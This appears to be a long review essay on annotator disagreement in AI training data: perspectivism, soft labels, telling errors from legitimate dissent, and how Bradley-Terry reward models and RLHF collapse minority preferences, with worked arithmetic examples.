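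Even after careful screening, ChaosNLI workers' accuracy on the near-unanimous check questions levelled off at about 92 percent. If slips are about as common on other items, carelessness alone could explain a 93–7 split, but not a 50–50 one. Some disagreement is technical noise, which counts against the most sweeping versions of perspectivism, such as the claim in *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) that the "ground truth" paradigm rests on a fallacy that treats disagreement as technical noise. But *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, also makes the useful point that recorded labels may understate disagreement. It reports that annotators in insecure jobs put compliance with the client ahead of their honest opinion so as not to lose pay.

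Careful people can also disagree about questions that have a correct answer. Basile and colleagues cite a study in which specialists disagreed in over half of cases about whether patients had Parkinson's disease, and a structured group discussion did not completely remove the disagreement. The premise that some disagreement persists among careful, competent people is therefore well supported, but this does not mean that both sides are right. Telling error from legitimate disagreement on a particular item requires further tests.

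### Who disagrees with whom

Perspectivists say that dissent doesn't fall on people at random, so majority labels serve some people worse than others even over many items. In a 2021 study that Fleisig and colleagues cite, Prabhakaran and colleagues found that aggregated labels agreed disproportionately often with white annotators. Frenda and colleagues describe the same study as showing that aggregation can leave some groups' views under-represented in data on offensive language, emotion and sentiment.

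This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose two groups hold opposite views of a comment, and 80 percent of the available annotators belong to the larger group. A randomly chosen panel of five will have a majority from the larger group 94 percent of the time, so the smaller group supplies a fifth of the annotators but decides only about 6 percent of the labels. The make-up of the pool therefore matters. Fleisig and colleagues note that US workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, are whiter and younger than the US population.

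Other studies have found differences between groups directly. In a 2022 study described by Frenda and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues hired annotators who identified as African American, as LGBTQ or as neither to judge whether online comments were toxic. The groups' labels differed by a statistically significant amount. Another study attributed disagreements about misogyny in Arabic tweets to the annotators' religious beliefs, but it had only three annotators, so the effect of belief is hard to separate from their other differences. Sirotkina used a much larger dataset, about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 US adults, to train a model that predicts which groups will view an image more favourably. The relevant division varied from image to image, so a photograph might divide people by party but not by some other trait.

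Demographic traits often do little to predict a person's labels. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict disagreement effectively in a hate speech task. Biester and colleagues (2022) found no significant gender differences across several tasks, including textual inference. In their own 2023 hate speech study, Fleisig and colleagues found that race was an important predictor but gender and education were not. Information about people's social media use and whether they considered toxic online content a problem helped a great deal.

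These findings are compatible with the evidence of group differences. Suppose that 65 percent of one group and 55 percent of another, equally large group would call a comment toxic. A survey of a few thousand people would easily detect the gap. But guessing "toxic" for everyone would be right 60 percent of the time, and knowing each person's group would not improve the guesses. A gap in averages can be almost useless for predicting a particular annotator's label and still matter a great deal for fairness, because it can tilt thousands of majority labels in the same direction.

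Sirotkina argues that political judgment depends on several traits at once, but earlier work looked at them one at a time. That is plausible, and Orlikowski and colleagues' result doesn't rule it out. Studying combinations takes much more data, though. Five traits with three values each make 243 combinations, so even 5,575 people would leave an average of only 23 per combination.

Disagreement can have a pattern without following demographic lines. If the same four annotators object whenever an assistant gives risky health advice, that is a pattern, even if they have nothing else in common. The evidence about demographic groups is also uneven. More than half of the perspectivist datasets that Frenda and colleagues surveyed concern hate speech and other abusive language, and only a few record the annotators' backgrounds. It is less certain how far the findings apply to judgments about a chatbot's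 helpfulness or caution.

### What soft labels leave out

Soft labels don't record who dissented, as the running example showed. Suppose annotators P, Q, R and S judge whether each of two replies is too cautious, and they split 2–2 on both. P and Q say "yes" to the first reply. The soft labels would be the same whether the two "yes" votes on the second reply came from P and Q or from a different pair.

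| Annotator | First reply | Second reply, if the same pair says yes | Second reply, if a different pair says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | yes |
| Q | yes | yes | no |
| R | no | no | yes |
| S | no | no | no |
| Soft label | yes 0.5, no 0.5 | yes 0.5, no 0.5 | yes 0.5, no 0.5 |

If the same pair says "yes" both times, there seem to be two camps. If P and R say "yes" to the second reply instead, each of the four has a different combination of views. The soft labels are identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from them which happened.

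What the developer should do depends on whether the annotators form two camps or the pairs differ. Suppose the assistant must have one fixed policy for each kind of reply, and the developer treats both kinds as too cautious. This matches four of the eight judgments in either case. With two camps, P and Q get what they want both times, and R and S never do. If the pairs differ, P gets it both times, Q and R once each, and S never. The developer could instead treat only the first kind as too cautious. With two camps, every annotator would then get what they want once. If the pairs differ, Q would get it both times and R never.

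Two items are not enough to show that there are camps. Four people can split 2–2 in six ways, and two of the six put P and Q against R and S. If the splits were random, the second reply would repeat the first division a third of the time, and the probability that ten further 2–2 splits would all repeat it is (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. So a developer can tell a stable division from chance with enough named judgments, but not with a thousand soft labels of 0.5.

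Basile and colleagues count training on soft labels as strong perspectivism, so even a strongly perspectivist project can lose the pattern in this way. The premise that aggregation destroys the pattern follows from arithmetic and is the most secure of the four.

### When the loss matters

Whether the lost information matters depends on the system. Plank accepts that a single truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as what the capital of Italy is or whether an image contains a bird. Fleisig and colleagues, however, mention image annotators who disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. If a written rule defines the right label, disagreement may show only where the rule is unclear. But a health assistant has to serve people who want different amounts of caution, so it matters to the developer whether the same users will be repeatedly dissatisfied.

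The loss is easiest to demonstrate in evaluation. A classifier that always gives the majority's answer scores 100 percent against single labels, no matter how many annotators disagreed. Frenda and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Gordon and colleagues that instead scores a classifier against many annotators' labels, after allowing for inconsistency in the answers. On a widely used dataset of toxic comments, the method showed that the usual measures can overstate how well classifiers perform.

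Nie and colleagues found something similar when they tested the leading language models of 2020. The models were almost perfect on items where people agreed but barely beat random guessing on the most divisive ones, which accounted for most of the errors the models shared. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the problem with the measure remains. To improve a model's accuracy on the parachute item, a developer would have to teach it to prefer one side of a 50–50 split.

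People who use a system's output to make decisions may also want to know when experts disagree. A doctor who sees only "no fracture" may send the patient home, but may order another scan if told that half of the radiologists saw a fracture. Basile and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that this information could make people less likely to rely on a system blindly.

They also argue on moral grounds that training a system on majority labels can make the majority's opinion look like objective advice, while keeping all the labels ensures that people with minority views are represented. Fleisig and colleagues add that a system's decisions affect some people more than others, so giving every annotator an equal vote may be unfair to those with the most at stake. These are good reasons to find out who dissents, but they don't settle how much weight dissenters should have.

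### What keeping disagreement costs

Advocates of perspectivism concede that it costs more. For yes-or-no tasks, Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators per item to get clear majorities. A developer who can afford 12,000 judgments could then label only 1,000 items, instead of 12,000 with one judgment each. Nie and colleagues paid crowdworkers up to 50 cents on average for ten items, so their 464,500 labels cost at most about $23,000, or $5 per item for 100 labels each. A hundred physicians would charge far more, and Basile and colleagues name medicine as a field where the expense may be impractical.

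They also warn that standard machine-learning methods are not designed for several labels per item, but Sirotkina points out that training on soft labels takes only a one-line change to the usual code. Models that predict individual annotators' labels require more work.

Evaluation is harder to fix, since researchers have to choose among measures that can rank the same models differently. Frenda and colleagues found that evaluation was one of the two least developed areas of perspectivist research. Checking the annotators is also harder, because low agreement no longer shows that someone did bad work. Nie and colleagues got round this with their near-unanimous check questions, but they first had to collect 50 labels for each candidate question to find them.

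Fleisig and colleagues raise two further problems for annotators. Dataset builders who want to represent minority views may ask the same small groups to do a lot of labelling, often of material that attacks them, and those groups may not get a better service in return. Detailed records can also threaten privacy. A dataset that lists someone's age, religion, sexual orientation and opinion of several hundred offensive posts could identify that person, especially if few annotators share those traits.

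Developers can reduce the privacy risk by identifying each annotator only by an arbitrary code. The codes are enough to show whether the same people keep dissenting, which distinguishes two camps from shifting pairs in the example of P, Q, R and S. But developers need demographic information to check whether a particular group keeps losing the vote. They also need it to check whether people from different backgrounds had a say, which Fleisig and colleagues think they should have even when they mostly agree.

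## Which disagreements deserve to be kept

A developer who keeps every dissenting label also keeps the mistaken ones. Sirotkina lists modeling noise as if it were someone's perspective among the risks of using strong perspectivism on factual tasks. Perspectivists therefore need a way to identify legitimate disagreement, meaning disagreement that remains among annotators who understand the task and have made no mistake. They can't do this from the labels alone, because labels don't include the reason for each answer.

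### Four ways to say no

Suppose a researcher asks A3, A5, A7 and A9 why they said the reply about running was not too cautious, and each gives a different explanation.

| Annotator | Explanation | Source of the disagreement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | Meant to press "yes" | A slip | Correct the label |
| A5 | Believes that running with a mild cold usually damages the heart | Missing knowledge | Supply the facts and ask again |
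| A7 | Took "too cautious" to mean "more cautious than a doctor would be", while the others took it to mean "more cautious than I would like" | Different readings of an unclear instruction | Clarify the question, or keep both readings apart |
| A9 | Read the question as the majority did and knows the same facts, but wants a health assistant to avoid even small risks | Different standards | Keep the label |

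Keeping A3's original label would represent nobody, since A3 never held that view. A5 did hold it, but might give it up after learning the facts. If A5 still says "no" afterwards, the disagreement had another source besides not knowing the facts.

A7 and the majority answered different questions, and a 60/40 split that mixes answers to both is hard to use for either. If the developer only wants to know what users would like, the developer should say so in the instructions and have the annotators answer again. If the developer also wants to know how the reply compares with a doctor's advice, each question needs its own labels.

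Only A9's label is a clear case of legitimate disagreement. Sirotkina's classification has four kinds of disagreement that better design can reduce and one irreducible kind, structured by the annotators' social identities, though Sirotkina does say that the boundary is a continuum and that many items contain both types. A9's label would not fit easily into this classification, because A9's wish for caution may have nothing to do with identity. Two social groups can also disagree because one knows something the other doesn't. A pattern in who disagrees is therefore not enough to show that a disagreement is legitimate. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) make the related observation that most fairness evaluations describe how results differ between annotators without specifying how they ought to differ.

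### Standing by a judgment

A simple way to find slips is to ask annotators the same question again. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking whether annotators agree with themselves, instead of removing those who disagree with others. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) similarly defines reliability as an annotator's consistency, regardless of the position they take. By that definition, A9 can be perfectly reliable even if outvoted on every item.

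Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, turned this idea into a procedure for separating errors from legitimate variation. They gave four annotators trained in computational linguistics 500 textual-inference items from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item. The annotators first judged whether the second sentence in each item was true, false or neither, given the first sentence. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it to the item still accepted their own explanation.

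One item pairs the statement that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the first sentence gives no maximum price, and all four annotators later accepted their explanations. A third chose "true", with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which all four later rejected, including the annotator who wrote it. The fourth chose "false" because the text mentions cents and not dollars. This annotator later rejected that explanation, but two of the others accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore counted "false" as an error, although they would have kept it if they had let the other annotators decide.

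| Labels kept | Different labels across the 500 items | Labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels whose authors stood by them | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that a majority of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators later judged about 15 percent of their original labels to be errors, which is a good reason not to treat every recorded label as a perspective. But items still had an average of 1.5 labels after they withdrew those errors, which means that much of the variation remained after reflection. Ordinary items would probably have fewer labels, because the researchers drew these from a set chosen for disagreement. The final rise in agreement to 0.69 is less informative, because removing labels that most of the group rejects tends to make the rest agree.

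The second round also didn't ask annotators to fully reconsider their labels. Someone can think an explanation makes sense and still prefer another label, as the annotators who accepted both "neither" and "false" for the newspaper item may have done. The annotators didn't reflect independently either, since they saw their colleagues' explanations and might have deferred to them.

A more basic weakness of stability as a criterion is that people can be consistently wrong. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of two annotators who are asked twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge says "true" both times and the other says "false" both times. Asking again would reveal a slip such as A3's but not a lack of knowledge.

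Chew and colleagues also reanalysed the VariErr data. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, the odds of error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. This is partly a result of their method, because they used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. When they defined an error as a label that its author later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Perhaps the annotators were right to stand by these labels, since an ambiguous item can support more than one label. But careless labels may also be easier to defend on items where almost any label is plausible.

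The four annotators also differed greatly in how readily they admitted mistakes. Chew and colleagues estimate that an annotator one standard deviation more self-critical than average would reject about 21 percent of their own labels, compared with about 2 percent for an annotator one standard deviation less self-critical. Four people are too few for precise estimates, but this criterion clearly has a problem, because an annotator who never admits a mistake would have a perfect record.

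### Giving a reason

A developer could instead keep a dissenting label only if the annotator can give a reason that bears on the question. Reasons are especially useful for finding different readings. If A7 explains that a doctor would have given the same advice, the developer can see that A7 was comparing the assistant with a doctor.

However, people can produce sensible reasons for choices they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to choose the better of two AI replies and then justify their choice. On four trials each, the justification page presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants did not notice 91 percent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the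 participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu's experiment doesn't show that people always invent their reasons. The participants couldn't see both replies while writing, and some of their justifications fitted the reply they had originally chosen. They probably cared little about most of the comparisons. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people detected between a third and a half of such swaps. A reason is therefore better evidence when the annotator has a settled view on the matter than when they have just compared two unfamiliar texts.

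Language models produce plausible reasons even more readily than people do. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) asked four models to explain each of the three possible labels for the 500 VariErr items and allowed them to decline if a label had no reasonable justification. Three models explained every label on every item, and the fourth averaged 2.87 labels per item. The human annotators had averaged 1.76, though they explained only the labels they had chosen.

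The models gave explanations lower validity scores when they compared them. One large model's scores for its own explanations averaged 0.85 out of 1 when it judged them one at a time, and 0.65 when it judged all those for an item together. Human annotators might also find it harder to defend a weak reason next to a good one, which is an argument for showing them each other's explanations, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

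Their method is slow, however. The four annotators spent about 164 hours on 500 items, or 20 minutes per item. Models may be able to do some of this work. In 2024, GPT-4 ranked the VariErr labels by how poorly their explanations supported them. Of the 100 labels it ranked worst, 46 were errors according to the annotators who had assigned them and later reviewed them. A random ranking would have found about 15, and a ranking based on the other annotators' judgments found 47.

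### Knowledge, bias and lived experience

The obvious remedy for missing knowledge is to require that annotators be informed. If annotator A5 learned that a mild cold rarely makes running dangerous and then changed the label, the developer would know the original "no" was a factual mistake.

A developer can also use this test to interpret patterns in disagreement. Chew and colleagues found that some pairs of VariErr annotators accepted each other's explanations more often than their general strictness would predict, though the analysis included people judging their own explanations, so self-approval may account for part of the effect. They took the result as evidence of shared interpretations, but warned that specialists might fall into one group and novices into another. If the novices joined the specialists after learning the relevant facts, the groups did not represent two legitimate standards,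 but if the division remained, a difference in knowledge would be a much less likely explanation.

But someone has to decide what counts as relevant knowledge, and Fleisig and colleagues argue that developers usually count formal training or fluency in a language and overlook lived experience. A person who has received racist abuse for years may recognise a threat that a linguist would miss. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kapania and colleagues, which reported that machine learning practitioners rarely recruited annotators for this kind of expertise and could not tell minority opinions from noise.

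Fleisig and colleagues think that two meanings of "bias" contribute to the problem. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it systematically differs from the true value. If a developer treats the average label as the truth, any annotator who regularly departs from it is biased by definition. In ordinary speech, a biased person is prejudiced against someone. The first kind of bias does not imply the second. When the dissenter belongs to the group that a post attacks and understands the post's context better than the other annotators, the average label may be the one that reflects prejudice.

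Lived experience is also a reason to give special attention to annotators who are affected by a system's decisions. They often know more about the consequences, and they have more at stake. But they can still make slips or hold false beliefs, and they disagree with one another. It may also be unclear who is affected. A health assistant's level of caution affects both people who give up exercise needlessly and people who get hurt because they ignored a symptom. Being affected therefore gives someone a claim to be consulted, but it doesn't make their labels correct.

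Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven", and say developers should openly choose a point on that range for each task. People with medical knowledge should judge medical facts, while all members of a community should decide its norms. The reply about running with a cold involves both facts and norms. Doctors know more than most users about the risk, but this doesn't give them special authority over how much risk a user should accept.

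### Hard cases

Suppose an assistant tells someone with a cold that they can take two remedies together. Eight of ten annotators call the reply safe, but the other two know that both remedies contain paracetamol and that the combined dose would be too high. The eight would probably give the same labels next month, and they could offer a relevant reason, such as that both remedies are sold without a prescription. They also take cold remedies themselves, so the question affects them. They fail only the requirement that annotators be informed. Storing the split as 80/20 would be little better than storing the majority's answer, because it would present a dangerous error as a popular point of view.

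In another case, nine annotators see a harmless phrase in a post and one reads it as a coded slur. Counting votes would make the tenth annotator look unreliable, and the Dawid–Skene method would give that person less weight if this happened often. But this disagreement is about a fact, which the developer can check by looking at how people use the phrase elsewhere. The tenth annotator might be wrong, since someone who knows many coded slurs may sometimes see one that isn't there. If the annotator is right, the other nine should hear the explanation and label the post again. They may still disagree about whether the author meant the phrase as an insult or was quoting someone else, but that disagreement would be better informed than the original vote.

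A dissenting judgment can be a problem even when the annotator isn't missing any knowledge. Suppose an assistant helps a user write an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords, and one annotator in ten finds this acceptable. Perhaps this person didn't notice the fraud, or thought the question was about writing quality. Either mistake calls for information or clarification. But suppose the annotator understands everything and believes that people who fall for such emails deserve to lose their money. That judgment may be stable and informed, and the annotator can give a reason for it. Asking only the people affected wouldn't necessarily exclude it either, since the fraudster is affected too.

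The developer has found a real difference in standards, but can keep the dissent in the dataset as a record of what someone thinks without giving it any weight in deciding which emails the assistant should write. Someone who believes in moral facts might say that the annotator is mistaken after all, but a developer could use this to sort labels only after deciding which moral views are correct. In practice, the developer has to set a limit. Fleisig and colleagues observe that task-specific limits often determine which variation to keep (a painting of a bird might be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat"), and that developers usually leave these limits unstated.

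Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden Consensus* that both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable answers to a question about the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Two annotators could know all of this and still choose different dates because they understand "Malaysia's independence" differently. Giving and explaining both dates would probably satisfy them both. There may also be a disagreement over standards, if people from Sabah or Sarawak think that an account beginning in 1957 treats their history as secondary. Explaining the dates would not settle which one a school should teach first.

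### Testing a claim of hidden consensus

Chua and colleagues use the independence question to introduce the broader claim that choosing one winning reply can hide others that people also consider valid. They tested this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three raters judged three AI-written replies to each prompt. They marked each reply as acceptable or not, could accept any number, and briefly justified each rating in writing.

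On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more of the three raters. Chua and colleagues call the extra replies "hidden consensus", because a developer who kept only the most accepted reply would discard them. They conclude that the data contain several points of view that a single winning reply cannot represent.

Before accepting this conclusion, it helps to ask how often the same result would occur without any such structure. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 64.9 percent. Suppose that every rating were an independent draw with a 64.9 percent chance of "acceptable", regardless of the rater, prompt or reply. The chance that at least two of three raters accept a given reply would be

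q = 0.649³ + 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 = 0.717

The chance that at least two of the three replies reach this majority would then be

0.717³ + 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 = 0.805

Independent acceptance would therefore produce about 86 such prompts, and the study found 85. The full distribution is also close. (The number of times each reply reached a majority implies that two replies did so on 44 prompts and all three on 41.)

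| Replies with majority acceptance | Prompts in the study | Expected from independent ratings, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| One | 21 | 18 |
| Two | 44 | 47 |
| Three | 41 | 39 |

Raters who accepted about two-thirds of replies at random would have produced the same headline figure of 79 percent, so it cannot be evidence of structured plurality. The actual raters may still have thought carefully about every reply.

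Chua and colleagues' checks do not remove this problem. They found 23 prompts on which all three raters accepted two or more replies, where independent ratings would give about 20. They also reasoned that if participants who accepted many replies were being indiscriminate, those participants would have accepted more replies that lacked majority support, but they found no such relationship. Independent ratings would not produce one either, because a reply that one participant has accepted reaches a majority if at least one of the other two raters accepts it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.351², or 88 percent, however many replies the participant accepts. The actual rates for individual participants ran from 71 to 100 percent.

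Another of their findings may depend on how they broke ties. Reply A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. On 44 prompts there was no unique winner. If ties went to the earlier letter, A would win about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19 even if the three replies were equally good and rated independently.

Raters can also find several replies acceptable without disagreeing about them. A prompt on which all three raters accept all three replies would count towards the 79 percent, but it contains no disagreement. If two replies each have the support of two out of three raters, at least one rater must have accepted both. The study is therefore better evidence that individuals often see more than one reasonable option than that they disagree with each other. A forced choice between replies would hide this, which matters when researchers score overseers who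 had to pick one option.

The written justifications could supply reasons, which the counts lack. Chua and colleagues give four examples of replies that a single-winner rule would discard. In one, about a village proverb, the reason for accepting the reply was that it treated the proverb as a gentle cultural invitation and not as a personal insult. That reason is relevant and suggests a specific local reading. The reason in another example, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, is less distinctive. That reply was accepted because it balanced moral principle with career obligations and offered realistic options, which people from many backgrounds might value.

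The researchers chose these four examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such reasons were. In each one, all three raters accepted the winning reply and only two accepted the discarded one. Choosing the winner would have removed an option that some people liked, but it would not have left any rater with a reply they found unacceptable.

A stronger test would use all the justifications. Readers who did not know who wrote each one could sort them by the consideration it relied on, such as religious duty, regional identity or practical usefulness. Each participant rated about 16 prompts on average, so researchers could check whether the same people kept appealing to the same considerations, and whether those considerations predicted which replies they accepted. The researchers would still need to find out whether participants knew the same facts and understood the prompts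 in the same way.

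## What a single-score reward model does with disagreement

Annotators may still prefer different replies after a developer has corrected their mistakes and supplied the missing facts. A reward model trained on their preferences gives each reply a single score, which has to represent everyone's opinion of it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reward modelling as a way of aggregating preferences, much like an election. Even if the developer never takes a vote, the training procedure determines how much each annotator's preference counts.

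### The Bradley-Terry formula

When annotators choose the better of two replies to a prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the replies' scores into the probability of each choice:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Only the gap between them matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent.

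The usual justification for the formula assumes that each reply has one true utility, the same for everybody. Each time annotators judge a reply, they perceive its utility with some random error, and they choose the reply that seems better. They disagree only because their errors differ, most often when two replies are nearly equal in quality. As Halpern and colleagues observe, this view treats annotators as interchangeable and conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. It cannot represent two groups who want different things, just as the Dawid–Skene method cannot represent two groups with different standards.

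Suppose 100 people compare two replies to the question about running with a mild cold. Reply A says that a gentle run is fine, and reply B recommends rest. Eighty prefer A and 20 prefer B. If the developer trains on all 100 labels, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.8, just as with a soft label. That corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

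If the developer keeps only the majority label, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, so training pushes them apart without limit. A penalty on large scores, a form of regularisation, stops this. In their mathematical analysis, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. With λ = 0.01, the gap would stop growing at about 3.9, as if 98 percent of people preferred A. A vote of 51 to 49 would produce the same gap, because the calculation no longer includes the size of the minority.

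In practice, a reward model is a neural network that scores replies from their text, so each pair also affects the scores of similar replies, and majority labels can have a less extreme effect. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of pairs like this one, each judged by a different panel of three people. Some panels will include at least two people who prefer B, so A will win the majority vote on about 90 percent of pairs, which gives a gap of about 2.15. If a single annotator judges each pair, A gets 80 percent of the labels and the gap is 1.39 again. Collecting one label per pair therefore preserves the 80/20 split across the dataset, although no individual pair shows any disagreement.

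A gap of 1.39 is also ambiguous. It could mean that 80 people firmly prefer A and 20 firmly prefer B, or that all 100 slightly prefer A and would choose B one time in five. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that a Bradley-Terry model can only shrink the gap when annotators disagree, so it has no separate way to represent that a reply divides people.

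### From scores to replies

In the last stage of training, which makes high-scoring replies more likely, developers usually add a penalty for leaving the starting model. The penalty is a weight, w, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones. If training finds the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, the probability of each reply y is

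π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/w)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/w). With a gap of ln 4, this factor is 4 raised to the power 1/w. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply, the results are as follows.

| Penalty weight | Odds of A over B | How often the chatbot recommends rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% of the time |
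| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 6% of the time |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | About once in a million replies |

A developer can keep all 100 labels and still get a chatbot that almost never gives the minority's preferred reply. Dissent narrows the gap between the replies' scores, but a low penalty weight magnifies even a small gap. Without any penalty, the optimal model always gives the top-scoring reply. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-based training methods, calls this preference collapse.

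A weight of 1 reproduces the 80/20 split only because the starting model gave both replies equal probability. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, at this weight, a reply's final probability is proportional to its probability before training on these preferences, multiplied by its share of preferences according to the reward model. If the starting model recommended rest 1 percent of the time, the trained model would do so about 0.25 percent of the time. If it recommended rest 90 percent of the time, the trained model would still do so 69 percent of the time, although 80 percent of people prefer the other reply.

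Users may not want an 80/20 mix anyway. If the chatbot picks replies at random in these proportions, without knowing who is asking, it still gives the minority's preferred advice to rest, but mostly to people who prefer reply A. Each person who prefers rest gets that advice only 20 percent of the time. Overall, people get their preferred reply 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if the chatbot always gives reply A.

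### Training as a Borda count

With more than two replies, a single-score model can give the top score to a reply that would lose a direct vote against another. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count if the data is unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random from all possible pairs, and the model can give each reply any score. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies.

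Suppose the developer adds reply C, which recommends rest like reply B but in clumsier wording. Of 100 people, 51 rank the replies A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the others by 51 votes to 49. But the Borda counts are:

- A: (51% + 51%) / 2 = 51%
- B: (49% + 100%) / 2 = 74.5%
- C: (49% + 0%) / 2 = 24.5%

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, without regularisation, are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

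| Comparison | People who prefer the first reply | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Although the model mispredicts every pair, its average prediction for each reply is correct. For A, the two predictions average 51 percent, the same as A's Borda count. The proof relies on this match. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which happens only if each reply's average predicted share equals its average actual share. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted share against every rival, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

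Policy training then magnifies the error. If the starting model gives the three replies equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the chatbot will give reply B about 1,200 times as often as A, even though a majority prefers A.

There is a case for choosing B, since everyone ranks it first or second while 49 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority, and cite the classic criticism that it rewards bland options. The influence of reply C is harder to defend. Nobody ranks C first and it offers no advice that B doesn't, but without C the developer would train on a 51–49 vote and A would get the higher score.

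Language models easily produce several versions of the same answer, so the top score can depend on how many versions of each answer were in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to a reply when the sample contains many similar ones. The developer then has to decide how close two replies must be to count as similar.

Keeping only majority labels can change the winner. If the developer replaces the 100 labels for each pair with the majority's choice before training, the model ranks replies by how many pairwise comparisons they win (the Copeland rule). A comes first with two wins, ahead of B with one and C with none. This assumes that the developer knows the whole group's majority choice for each pair. If separate panels of three judged many similar prompts, A would beat B only about 51.5 percent of the time, and B would still get the top score.

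The assumption that pairs are sampled uniformly holds if annotators rank all the replies to a prompt and the developer splits each ranking into pairs, because every pair then appears equally often. Halpern and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for other ways of sampling, in which replies that appear more often as rivals count for more in the average. The assumption that the model can give each reply any score is more doubtful, because a real model uses the same parameters to score every reply. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two replies in the opposite order from every annotator. The proof constructs special cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

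### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate another problem with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students with college admissions. A company trains the chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This makes its replies slightly better for most customers but much worse for low-income students, who need the information to work out how to pay for college.

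Suppose 80 percent of the customers lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, and the other 20 percent, the low-income students, gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit per customer by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.6 units. But the labels would be 80 to 20 against mentioning it in both cases, because a comparison records only which reply someone prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank replies by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

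Keeping named judgments wouldn't solve this problem, because they could show which customers kept asking for information about the grant but not how much those customers needed it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model does rank replies by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every reply. Random misjudgments might satisfy this condition, but the Pell Grant case does not, because income affects how people value one reply much more than how they value the others.

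Borda count can also be read as each reply's average percentile in people's private rankings. A reply can't rank higher than first on someone's list, however badly that person needs it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with artificial data in which each option was a number from 0 to 1, equal to its average benefit. Options below 0.8 gave everyone that benefit, while options from 0.8 upwards gave half the population twice as much and the other half nothing. A standard reward model closely followed the Borda count, which places the 0.9 option below the 0.5 option because half the population ranks the 0.9 option at the bottom.

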